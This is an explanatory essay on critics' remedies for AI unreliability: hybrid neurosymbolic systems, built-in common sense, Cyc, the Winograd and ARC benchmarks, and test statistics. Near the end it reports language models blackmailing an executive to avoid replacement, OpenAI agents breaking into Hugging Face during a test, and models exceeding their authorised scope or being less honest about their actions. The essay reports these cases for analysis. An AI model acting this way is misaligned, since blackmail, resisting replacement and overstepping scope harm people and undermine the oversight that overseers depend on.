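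Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) contrasts coding agents with the expert systems of the 1980s, which stored a specialist's knowledge as rules. In a coding agent, the model supplies the expertise, while the harness manages permissions, tools and memory but contains no knowledge of the subject. Marcus's 2020 programme gave symbols nearly the opposite role, since they were to hold the knowledge and support the reasoning. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) likewise compares harnesses to operating systems, because agents start other agents much as one process starts another.

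Some harnesses do organise the work more closely. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, finds that Claude Code enforces a sequence of research, synthesis, implementation and verification, and restricts the tools that its subordinate agents may use. OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, originally let the model organise the work, though it has since gained more structure. Both do well on realistic tests. If Claude Code succeeded mainly because of its prescribed steps, Codex, which had fewer, should have done worse than it did.

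### What tools contribute, and what "neurosymbolic" means

Tools support Marcus's case better than the harness does. When a language model writes a program and an interpreter runs it, the interpreter computes with variables. The network in his 1997 experiment could not copy odd numbers after training on even ones. A language model can copy any number by writing a one-line copying program, although it still has to choose the right program.

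Experiments with tools support part of this argument. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained a state space model, a type of neural network, to use an external memory, then tested it on problems longer than those in its training. Tool use made this generalisation possible, but the gains were more limited on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Chiatti and colleagues warn that language models are often unreliable at selecting tools and combining their results, and that an early mistake can spread through later steps.

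Tool use is also older than Claude Code. Two methods that Chiatti and colleagues discuss, ReAct and Toolformer, date from 2022 and 2023, and Marcus's own list of neurosymbolic systems includes Code Interpreter, which OpenAI released in 2023. If calling ordinary software is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, language models became neurosymbolic years before the leak. That weakens Marcus's explanation of why Claude Code is so good, because other systems had tools too. The Infobae columnist, who builds such systems for companies, recalls writing rules for each case until 2025, because a model left alone for ten steps in a loop strayed from its task. If he is right, agents needed better models as well as better harnesses.

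Before the leak, critics had accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. In a 2025 Hacker News thread that NotInOurNames started, one commenter said Marcus had long called language models the wrong approach and now claimed only that a language model with a code interpreter was neurosymbolic. Another argued that Python is not part of the machine that learns, and that using Python didn't make the commenter symbolic either.

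The first complaint is partly unfair. Marcus was already using a broad definition in 2020, when he counted Google Search and OpenAI's Rubik's cube robot as hybrids. Many specialists define hybrids just as broadly. Chiatti and her sixteen co-authors say the symbolic component can be any computer program, and they call ordinary industrial software built around neural networks "implicitly neurosymbolic".

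Such a broad definition makes the prediction very easy to fulfil. Marcus held that virtually all software manipulates symbols, and every neural network in use runs inside some software. Claude Code's source contains a short list of swear words that it searches for to detect frustrated users, and under the broad definition this counts as symbolic AI too. Chiatti and colleagues avoid the problem by grading systems on four scales, including how explicit their reasoning is and what assurances they give, instead of sorting them into hybrids and non-hybrids. AlphaProof scores high on assurances. Chiatti and colleagues describe the conventional code in industrial products as brittle, with informal reasoning, and say that assurances remain its weakest point.

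Marcus wrote in the same article that neurosymbolic AI was "just the *starting point*". The first of his four steps had happened, he said, but the other three, concerning knowledge, reasoning and internal models of the world, were still to come. *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* added that the approach was no panacea and that Claude Code still made plenty of mistakes and couldn't be trusted. This is hard to reconcile with his post on X in May, which called its success "complete vindication" of everything he had said since 2001 (Marcus, 2026). His prediction that developers would add symbolic software to neural networks came true. He had also predicted that the combination would lead to AI that people can rely on, but by his own account that had yet to happen.

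### Hybrid and purely neural robots compared

A fairer test of the remedy is to give a hybrid and a purely neural system the same task. Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Price Is Not Right*, comparing three systems on a version of the Tower of Hanoi with numbered blocks, using a simulated robot arm.

The end-to-end system was π0, a vision-language-action model, a kind of neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The researchers trained it further on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete games with three blocks, and gave it the single command "Play Towers of Hanoi". The planner-guided system was another copy of π0 that received a correct plan one step at a time. The hybrid learned from only 50 demonstrations of stacking. From these, and from human labels on the transitions between states, it inferred symbolic actions, each with conditions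 and effects. A conventional planner then found the sequence of moves, and small neural networks carried them out.

| Task | Hybrid | End-to-end network | Planner-guided network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three-block puzzle | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four-block puzzle, absent from training | 78% | 0% | 0% |

Training the hybrid took 34 minutes, compared with more than a day and a half for each neural model, and used less than one seventieth of the energy.

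Most of the gap on the three-block puzzle could come from errors in movement rather than from the advantages of symbolic planning. The puzzle takes seven moves. A system that has an 87% chance of succeeding at each move, independently of the others, completes all seven about 38% of the time (0.87⁷ ≈ 0.38). The end-to-end network achieved 34%. The same calculation gives 93% for the hybrid, which achieved 95%. Real moves are not independent, so this is only a rough check, but it agrees with Duggan and colleagues' observation that the network failed mainly in its movements and seldom in the order of its moves.

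Clumsiness can't fully explain the failures on the four-block puzzle, because a system that got each move right 87% of the time would still complete all fifteen about 12% of the time. Both neural systems tended to repeat the opening of the three-block game and carried the first block to the wrong platform. This is the failure outside the training distribution that Marcus described. The planner-guided network failed even though it had the correct instructions, so attaching a symbolic planner to a neural network did not make it reliable. The whole hybrid worked better on this task, but the experiment can't show how much the symbols contributed, because the hybrid also had a separate detector to locate the blocks, a specialised controller for each action, and different training data. Marcus acknowledged that the hybrid was purpose-built and that a general system would have to work out for itself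 what each occasion required.

Most other comparisons had similar results. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) used a neural network to extract a few relevant facts from images of a simulated household, and symbolic search to plan the chores. The system completed 90.3% to 99.5% of tasks, depending on the model and the test, and a small network with symbolic search was more reliable than a much larger one that handled the whole task itself. *SkipVLA* (2026) comes closer to a controlled experiment, because it tested the same two neural models with and without classical planning on three real pick-and-place tasks. Planning raised the success rate, and it cut energy use by an average of 52.4% for one model and 29.1% for the other. All of these tasks have clear goals and a limited range of actions, the conditions in which a symbolic planner should do best.

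*Vector-Quantized World Model* (2026) offers a possible counterexample. By playing with a Tower of Hanoi puzzle, its robot learned how one state leads to another, and it combined these transitions into plans. It reached 100% task progress on a real four-disk puzzle without a symbolic description of it. But vector quantisation turns observations into a limited set of discrete codes, and a system that searches for a path between these codes could itself be considered a symbol manipulator. Bengio and Marcus could therefore both claim that the result supports their positions.

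### Guarantees and reasoning shortcuts

The robot experiments measured how often a system succeeds. Safety-critical uses may need the stronger assurance that certain failures will never happen, and this is where symbolic methods have their clearest advantage. Marra and colleagues contrast a penalty during training, which only encourages a network to obey a rule, with a separate layer, which researchers call a shield, that checks each proposed action and blocks or repairs any that break the rule. Unlike a penalty, a shield continues to work on cases that were not in the network's training data.

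The guarantee holds only relative to a specification, the formal statement of what the system must do, and only if the network's symbols mean what the specification's writer intended. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Because both require the same action, the network may learn to represent pedestrians as red lights. It still stops whenever it should, satisfies its rules, and passes any test of its driving alone. But if engineers reuse the network in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for people, the vehicle may drive into pedestrians even though its rules are correct.

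This is a reasoning shortcut, in which a system satisfies its symbolic rules by giving the symbols the wrong meanings. In an even simpler case, a network labels three pictures of handwritten digits, and its only training signal is that the first two digits must add up to the third. The network can always satisfy this rule without learning anything about digits by labeling every picture 0, since 0 + 0 = 0.

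Shortcuts can lead hybrids to give right answers for the wrong reason. The critics had found the same fault in neural networks, such as the skin cancer detector that learned to recognise rulers. A symbolic component makes the fault easier to find, because people can inspect the symbols and see, for example, that the system has labelled a pedestrian as a red light. But it doesn't prevent the fault, and an engineer who trusts the formal guarantee may not inspect the symbols.

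Marra and colleagues discuss several defences. Developers can train the network on human labels for the intermediate concepts, so that "pedestrian" and "red light" each have their own examples, or let users correct a concept when the network gets it wrong. Direct labels are expensive, and relying on them removes some of the appeal of hybrids, many of which are supposed to learn their concepts from the rules and the final answers alone. Adding more rules also helps by eliminating some of the wrong interpretations, but more than one interpretation may still satisfy all the rules.

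## Building in common sense

The critics' second remedy for AI's lack of understanding was to supply common sense, meaning the everyday knowledge of objects, time, space, causes and people that is rarely stated because everyone has it. A machine can make little use of a rule about pedestrians, for example, if it has no concept of a pedestrian. In their 2019 New York Times article, Marcus and Davis called for computers that "innately grasp" time, space and causality from the moment they are assembled.

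Their request makes three claims at once:

- AI needs common sense to be reliable.
- It needs common sense as explicit knowledge, in statements that a program can combine and a person can inspect.
- Some of this knowledge must be in place before learning starts.

AI could need common sense even if that knowledge doesn't have to be built in or stated explicitly. This would be the case if a machine could learn common sense from text or video and store it in the weights of a neural network. It could also be true that some knowledge must be built in but doesn't have to be stated explicitly, since convolution builds an assumption into a network without stating it.

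### Which claims the diagnoses support

Marcus and Davis observed that a child who sees a cheese grater for the first time can work out why the holes have sharp edges and where to hold it. They said no AI system of the time understood how an object's shape relates to its function. They also noted that a photograph of two Siamese cats is unremarkable, but one of two Derek Jeters must be fake, because there are many Siamese cats and only one Derek Jeter, the baseball player. A network can learn to recognise Jeter and Siamese cats without learning this difference.

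These are good reasons to want common sense, and the diagnosis that machines lack understanding supports the first claim almost by definition. Brittleness supports it less directly, since broader training data might reduce brittleness as much as common sense would. The wish to inspect and correct what a machine has learned is a reason to make its knowledge explicit. Overtrust and hype support none of the three claims, since a film executive who believes an algorithm without evidence will go on believing it whether or not it has common sense.

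The case for building knowledge in is weaker, because knowledge that nobody teaches can still come from experience. Marcus and Davis wrote that nobody has to teach people explicitly that two animals can't ordinarily be in the same space at the same time, but a child spends months watching and handling solid things that never pass through one another.

Marcus gave a better argument in 2020, when he wrote that the more a system knows at the outset, the fewer possibilities it has to search as it learns. He thought it wasteful to make every system learn from scratch that objects continue to exist when hidden. This suggests that built-in knowledge would make learning more efficient. His argument that learning without it would fail relied on the poor record of the large networks that companies had built by then, and that record could change. He also accepted that people learn the vast majority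 of what they know.

### Core knowledge and causal models

The idea of innate knowledge came from developmental psychology, where some psychologists hold that infants are born with a few systems of knowledge about objects, space, number and agents, called core knowledge. Mitchell (2020), in *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*, reported on a workshop where thirty researchers from several fields discussed what understanding requires, and core knowledge came first on their list. According to her report, people and other animals seem to be born with, or to "develop very early on," a grasp of how objects behave. Knowledge that develops early may be learned, in which case a machine could learn it too.

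Mitchell put as much weight on abstraction and analogy, which let people apply a concept in new situations. One workshop participant suggested testing whether a machine understands "jump" by asking it to jump, point out who is jumping, act out a jump with two fingers, and jump without hitting the ceiling. Participants also discussed how babies learn. Mothers unconsciously exaggerate the sounds of speech, producing examples close to the boundary between sounds, and babies seem to attend to these more than to ordinary speech. If that is part of how understanding develops, one remedy is to change which examples a machine learns from and let it seek them out.

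Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematics of cause and effect, wanted machines to have causal models. As Commonweal explains, he describes a three-level "Ladder of Causation", with counterfactual questions, of the form "What would have happened if...?", at the top. A barometer can illustrate all three levels. On the first, a system notices that storms often follow when the needle drops:

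*P(storm | needle is low) > P(storm)*

On the second, it predicts the effect of an action. Someone who pushes the needle down by hand doesn't bring on a storm, which Pearl's notation expresses with the word "do":

*P(storm | do(needle is low)) = P(storm)*

On the third, it reasons about a past that didn't happen, such as whether yesterday's storm would have come if the barometer had been broken. Records of needles and storms can't settle the second question by themselves, because they fit both the hypothesis that the needle causes storms and the hypothesis that falling air pressure moves the needle and causes storms. To settle it, a system needs an assumption about causes or an experiment.

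Pearl makes a stronger case for explicit causal knowledge than the New York Times article does, because his method works on a diagram of what causes what. His argument gives only limited support to innateness, because a machine could learn what causes what. A robot could push the needle and see what happened, and a language model can read about the results of other people's experiments.

### Cyc and hand-written knowledge

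Doug Lenat began the longest attempt to write common sense down in 1984. His system, Cyc, stores it as logical statements that people enter by hand. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, showed how it would decide whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling:

1. The system supposes that the parent is not smiling, and looks for a contradiction.
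2. A daughter is one's child, and people love their children, so the parent loves her.
3. The parent can see who is walking, and the girl has never walked before. A first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. When someone you love accomplishes something significant, it makes you happy, and happy people smile.
5. The parent must therefore be smiling, which contradicts the supposition.

The chain of steps also serves as the explanation, so a user who doubts the answer can find the rule responsible. But most of these rules are true only by default. Lenat and Marcus therefore called the result a strong argument rather than a proof, and warned that errors become more likely as the chain grows. Cyc often produced arguments a hundred steps long. If each step held 99% of the time, independently of the others, all hundred would hold only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Real steps aren't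 independent, and Cyc also weighed arguments for and against an answer, but the calculation shows why sound logic alone doesn't make everyday reasoning reliable.

Cyc's staff gathered its knowledge by reading random texts and looking for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", the reader must know that horses have heads and barns don't. The staff then generalised each fact as far as they safely could, in this case to animals. After four decades and 2,000 person-years of work, Cyc held tens of millions of hand-written assertions.

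Cyc's general theorem prover was also too slow. It could in principle reason from any of Cyc's statements, but after more than a million queries in a row timed out, Lenat's team turned it off. Cyc relied instead on over 1,100 specialised reasoners, including one for balancing chemical equations. When a new application ran too slowly, the team often wrote another reasoner for it. Cyc could express almost anything, but much of its practical ability came from methods people had designed for particular kinds of problem.

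Marcus himself wrote in 2020 that the payoff from Cyc was not compelling and that most people who knew of it regarded it as a failure. Three years later he and Lenat proposed combining Cyc with a language model so that each could check the other. A claim from the language model would be suspect if no logical argument supported it, and a deduction from Cyc would be suspect if nothing like it appeared in human writing. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception outside Lenat's company as lukewarm and suggests that this may be partly because Cyc is closed and proprietary. Because Cyc is closed, it was also hard for outsiders to try the proposal.

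### Knowledge from crowds

The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle tried a cheaper way of collecting explicit knowledge. BigDATAwire's *DARPA Embraces ‘Common Sense’ Approach to AI* (2018) reported that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had doubled the institute's budget that year to expand its common-sense research. The institute called the new effort Project Alexandria.

In 2019 researchers at the institute and the University of Washington released ATOMIC, a collection of about 877,000 if-then statements about everyday events, gathered from paid online workers. In one, if X compliments Y, Y will probably return the compliment. A program that reads "Maria complimented Tom on his cooking" can match Maria to X and Tom to Y, and infer that Tom will probably compliment her back. The statements are loose English phrases, so they were much faster to write than Cyc's logic, but a program can't chain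 them with the same precision.

A collection like this also leaves out most events, so the researchers trained a language model on ATOMIC to produce plausible statements about the missing ones. Human judges accepted roughly three quarters of its best guesses. The network extended the explicit knowledge, but in a form that nobody could read directly. This was progress on the first of the three claims but weakened the second.

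### Machine Common Sense

In October 2018, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, invited proposals for a programme that would test both infant-like learning and learning from text. According to DARPA's *Machine Common Sense (MCS)* (2018), the programme was to start in June 2019 and run for 48 months. Knapp reported in *How do you teach common sense?* that DARPA requested $6.2 million for the programme's first budget year. The programme was part of a $2 billion campaign of AI research, according to Defense One's *DARPA wants AI with common sense* (2018).

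One group of teams had to build systems that could deal with objects, places and agents as well as an 18-month-old child. DARPA let them either build models in advance or have the systems learn everything from scratch, so it took no side on innateness. Evaluators would test the systems using violation of expectation, a method from infant research. Babies look longer at events that surprise them, and a machine would have to produce a measurable signal of surprise at the same events. By the fourth year, DARPA wanted the systems to match human performance on 80% of the prediction milestones and 50% of the problem-solving milestones.

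*Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023), a study that the programme helped to fund, compared machines with babies. In one kind of test, an animated shape repeatedly moves to the same one of two objects. The experimenters then swap the objects' positions. A viewer who thinks the shape wants that object will expect the shape to follow it to its new position. The researchers collected 288 responses from 11-month-olds across six tasks, and found that the infants treated agents as rational and goal-directed. Three neural networks that had learned from examples failed to reproduce what the infants knew.

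The result shows that those networks had not learned what the babies knew, but not whether the babies were born knowing it, because by eleven months they had watched people reach for things thousands of times. IBM Research's *IBM, MIT and Harvard release “Common Sense AI” dataset at ICML 2021* (2021) introduced two models that allow a more direct comparison on a related test. One had knowledge of objects, physics and planning built in, and the other was a neural network that learned from examples. The first coped better with unfamiliar situations, which favours built-in knowledge on small tasks whose structure the designers know in advance.

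DARPA (2022) announced that the programme had also produced better robots, using systems trained only in simulation. According to Terra Daily's *AI Improves Robotic Performance in DARPA's Machine Common Sense Program* (2022), a robot hand grasped unfamiliar objects with over 93% success. Another robot walked over slippery, leaf-covered steps without vision. These useful skills are closer to balance and coordination than to knowing what a cheese grater is for. The knowledge of physics came partly from the simulator, whose equations people had written, so the engineers had built that knowledge into the robot's training rather than the robot itself.

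A separate group of teams had to build a system that learned common sense by reading the web. DARPA's target was 80% correct answers on the Allen Institute's multiple-choice tests by the fourth year. By 2021 one of the institute's language models had passed 80% on the tests of physical interaction, social interaction and likely explanations. The infant-like systems did less well. David Moore, a psychologist who worked on their evaluation, later gave a "post-mortem" talk on the programme, *What Developmental Science brings to the creation of Artificial General Intelligence*. According to its abstract, the talk would cover the weaknesses in AI that the programme had exposed.

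Marcus also tried to apply the remedy commercially. Carroll, in *Gary Marcus on Artificial Intelligence and Common Sense*, introduced him as founder and chief executive of Robust.AI, which he had started in 2019 with the roboticist Rodney Brooks and others. The company originally aimed to build a general "cognitive engine" that would give many kinds of robot common sense. Marcus later left, and the company turned to selling Carter, a robotic cart that helps warehouse workers move goods. A robot needs far less common sense in a warehouse than in a home. A narrow product evidently reached customers before a general one, though this doesn't refute the original idea.

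### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Davis had helped to create the best-known test of whether machines have common sense. Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge around 2010, and its most famous example is a pair of sentences:

*The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.*

*The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.*

In the first sentence "it" is the trophy, and in the second it is the suitcase. Only one word differs, so a rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gets one sentence right and the other wrong. The test used one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so such a rule would score 50% on average. The designers also excluded sentences that could be solved by word association. They rejected "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. The remaining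 sentences seemed to require knowledge of the world, such as the fact that an object won't fit into a container smaller than itself.

Good Winograd schemas were hard to write. Davis wrote about three an hour, and the standard collection has only 285 sentences. At a 2016 contest, no system did much better than chance. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first score above chance, 57.1%, to 2018. Language models raised this to 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November.

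A language model can answer such a question without any stated rule about containers. It replaces "it" with each candidate, giving "because the trophy is too large" and "because the suitcase is too large", and chooses the candidate that makes the sentence more probable. Training on large amounts of ordinary text made these probabilities useful, and further training on similar puzzles improved them. The model that reached 90.1% was also trained on WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 problems written by online workers.

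In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2022) accepted that machines had beaten the test and concluded that it had never been an adequate test of common sense. They admitted they had assumed that machines must use knowledge to interpret these pronouns because people do. A model might also have learned enough about sizes to interpret a pronoun but be unable to use that knowledge to pack a suitcase. In a workshop report, Mitchell also mentioned subtle biases in the test sentences that statistical models could exploit.

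The designers lowered their opinion of the test after machines passed it, but others had warned them beforehand. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, predicted that a smart graduate student could beat the test, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5%.

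Still, the critics had offered these sentences as a case where a machine would need to draw on a body of common-sense knowledge, and networks trained on text succeeded without anyone writing that knowledge down. This doesn't settle how much common sense the networks had, but it is evidence against the critics' claim that AI needs such knowledge in explicit form, at least for this task.

### Everyday failures and newer tests

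Models still made silly mistakes after passing the test. Lenat and Marcus reported in 2023 that ChatGPT wrote that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then wrote that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Anyone who knows that Romeo commits suicide knows that he dies, so the mistake suggests that the model had stored a fact without its most obvious consequence. ChatGPT also answered wrongly when asked whether skateboard wheels that weren't round would work as well as round ones.

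These were single answers from a chatbot that was more than three years old by October 2026, so they provide little evidence about its successors. Retesting a current model on the same questions would be less informative than it seems, because they have been in print since 2023 and a newer model may have been trained on them. New questions of the same type would be a fairer test.

Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues built a test on that principle. Their software generates many variations of short stories, with questions about physical events and people's behaviour. They compared 147 people with four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and the reasoning model o3-mini. People generally did better, especially at inferring what someone intends and what an object is for, the ability Marcus and Davis had illustrated with the cheese grater. Newer and larger models have since replaced all four,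 so the gap may have narrowed, but the result shows that models that could already handle the Winograd sentences still had trouble with everyday inferences.

### World models

By 2025 several laboratories were working on world models, systems that predict how a scene will change and often how it will respond to an action. A robot with a good world model could predict that a cup will fall if it pushes the cup off a table. These models resemble the internal models of people, objects and events that Marcus had asked for in 2020, but most of the new systems learn about the physical world from video.

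Meta's V-JEPA network provides the clearest test of the innateness claim. Researchers trained it by hiding parts of ordinary videos and having it predict an abstract description of what was missing. They then adapted the method used to test infants, comparing the network's prediction error on possible and impossible events. If it has learned that objects persist, its error should be larger when a ball rolls behind a screen and is gone once the screen is removed than when the ball is still there. Meta's team reported in 2025 that V-JEPA distinguished possible from impossible events far better than chance, and that a version trained on only a week of video also beat chance. The team concluded that a machine can acquire some intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge.

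Marcus and Davis could answer that "some" is not enough for a household robot, and later results support them. In June 2025, Meta released a harder set of videos that tested whether models knew that objects persist, keep their properties, move continuously and don't pass through one another. Most models scored close to chance, while people were almost perfect. Models had learned part of what infants know by training on video, but this knowledge was limited to simple scenes and did not yet carry over to complicated ones.

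Designers of world models also disagree about how much structure to provide. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a scene that a user can explore for a few minutes, without an explicit three-dimensional model of it. The network has to learn to keep a wall looking the same when the user turns back to it. World Labs, co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, builds systems that output an explicit three-dimensional scene, so a space with fixed positions is part of the design. World Labs' approach is closer to what Marcus and Davis wanted, though it builds in space but not causality, which must still be learned or added.

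The interest in world models supports the critics' first claim, because researchers would hardly need them if text alone gave machines a dependable grasp of the physical world. It gives less support to the third claim, since designers who build something in tend to choose a general form, such as three dimensions or a way of dividing up a scene, and let the networks learn most of the rest.

### Understanding harm and avoiding it

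Marcus and Davis also claimed that common sense would ease some of the fears about powerful AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had imagined a machine that is told to make paper clips and keeps going until it has turned the whole world into them, people included. Marcus and Davis thought such stories came from extrapolating from the mindless systems of the time. They argued that a system that can only calculate correlations has no concept of harm, but one that knows about time, space and causality could follow an instruction such as Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm.

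The first half of this argument is sound, because a machine can't reliably obey "do no harm" if it doesn't know that a knife cuts or that a person can't breathe under water. But knowing what an instruction means doesn't give a machine a reason to follow it, just as understanding the law against burglary doesn't stop burglars from breaking it. Bostrom's machine might understand that its factory will kill people and carry on because its goal is paper clips. Common sense would even make it better at getting past anyone who tried to stop it.

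Tests that Anthropic published in June 2025 show that a system can identify an action as wrong, receive an instruction against it, and still take it. In a simulated company, language models from several developers learned that an executive planned to replace them and found evidence of his affair. Many of them blackmailed him, and some noted in their written reasoning that this was unethical before they did it. Explicit instructions not to do such things made blackmail less common but didn't eliminate it. The situation was artificial and left the models few other options, so the tests don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

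Asimov's law is also hard to apply, even for someone who wants to obey it. Lenat and Marcus gave the example of a doctor who causes a patient pain by snapping a dislocated shoulder back into place. Their 2023 list of sixteen requirements for trustworthy AI has separate entries for broad knowledge and ethics. In the ethics entry, they wrote that ethical principles conflict, change over time and are never universally agreed on. By then Marcus no longer treated good behaviour as easy to program once a machine understood time, space and causality.

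## Harder tests and safety engineering

The critics hoped that hybrid designs and built-in common sense would make machines more capable. They also proposed remedies that could work with unreliable machines: harder tests to expose faults, and safety engineering to stop those faults from causing harm.

### Marcus's four challenges

In 2018, Marcus suggested four kinds of test that a system could not pass just by training on a large set of labelled examples:

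- watching an arbitrary video, or reading a text, and answering open-ended questions about it, such as what will happen if the villain succeeds;
- answering school science questions that require inference and general knowledge as well as a web search;
- playing many games and carrying knowledge between them, so that practice at one shooting game helps with another that has different images and equipment;
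- building things such as tents or IKEA shelves by following instructions, without vast amounts of trial and error.

He thought no single challenge would be enough, because intelligence has many dimensions. The proposal fit his diagnosis, since someone who expects systems to fail outside their training distribution should test them there.

Machines made uneven progress on the list. In 2018 a robot in Singapore assembled an IKEA chair, but its designers had specified the steps, while Marcus wanted the robot to work them out from the instructions. In 2019 the Allen Institute's Aristo program correctly answered over 90% of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on New York's eighth-grade science exam. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its SIMA agent, trained on other video games, did nearly as well on an unfamiliar one as an agent trained on that game alone.

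Marcus set no pass marks, so people could disagree about whether a result like SIMA's met his challenge. The Winograd schemas had a clear pass mark but measured too little. A better test would need clear scoring and a good explanation of what the score means.

### Chollet's measure and the ARC puzzles

François Chollet, a Google engineer who had created the Keras neural network library, offered such an account in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy skill by building in knowledge or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A simplified version of his formula is:

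*intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)*

Generalisation difficulty is how much a task requires beyond what the system could get from its training. If two programs play a new game equally well, but one needed ten practice games and the other ten million, the first scores far higher.

Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) puts the idea into practice without calculating the formula. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must infer from a few pairs of coloured grids. The puzzles assume only core knowledge, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. One of the original puzzles includes this pair, where G is green, Y is yellow and a dot is black:

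```
Input           Output
. . . . . .     . . . . . .
. . G . . .     . . G . . .
. G . G . .     . G Y G . .
. . G . G .     . . G Y G .
. . . G . .     . . . G . .
. . . . . .     . . . . . .
```

The rule is to turn black squares yellow wherever green squares completely enclose them. A solver might first guess that any black square between two green ones turns yellow, but other example pairs rule this out, because shapes with a gap in their outline stay empty. The solver then applies the rule to a new grid and must get every square right. Remembering the answers to other puzzles doesn't help much, though practice on similar puzzles may.

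The original ARC remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. The winner of a 2020 contest solved roughly a fifth of the hidden puzzles, and OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024, or 87.5% with much more computing power. OpenAI had trained o3 on part of the public puzzle set, so Chollet's limit on experience was hard to enforce.

ARC-AGI-2, which followed in March 2025, used puzzles that combine several rules or make a rule depend on context. Leading models scored below 10% at first. By December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had passed 50%, and in February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6%.

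### ARC-AGI-3 and the two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with small games that have no instructions, so a player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, which brings the test closer to Chollet's idea of efficiency. The best of the leading models scored about 0.5% at launch, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July.

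In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, had used two harnesses. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's model and keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed for Astra.

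Memory mattered more than extra reasoning. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, including none, while its Standard scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its reasoning. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past that game's first level.

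Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW corrected the comparison and admitted making the same mistake.

Astra also learned quickly. With the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient. It recorded the rules and its plans in its own algebraic shorthand, with entries such as "extend8 to3", and both Marcus and Bengio could cite those notes as support for their views. When another harness allowed it to run code, it wrote maze solvers and planners for particular games.

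These results are strong evidence against the view that systems built on neural networks can't work out unfamiliar rules from limited experience. Some doubt remains about how unfamiliar the games were, since a developer can train a model on thousands of similar ones. ARC Prize did not claim that Astra had reached human-level general intelligence, and pointed out that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of the real world.

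### From a high score to reliable use

A benchmark score is a poor guide to how often a product will fail, because users give the product different tasks from those in the test. The number of failures also depends on how heavily the product is used. A service that answers 99.9% of requests correctly still fails a thousand times a day if it receives a million requests. In the two Astra tests, changing the software around the same model lowered its score by 37 percentage points. A company therefore needs to test the whole product it will release.

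Reliability also includes staying within one's instructions, which the ARC games do not measure. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. A good result for one version doesn't necessarily carry over to the next. OpenAI withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest about its actions and more inclined to exceed its scope, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

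A system can pass every trial in a test and still fail in ways that the test was too short to catch. If a system has a probability *p* of failing on each independent trial, it passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 trials that resemble real use, all without a failure. For one in a million, the tester needs about three million.

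Showing that self-driving cars are safe would take an impractical amount of test driving. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than American drivers. A change to the software could make some of those miles irrelevant. Engineers in other fields face the same statistical problem, which is one reason they do not rely on testing alone.

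### Margins, fail-safes and maintenance

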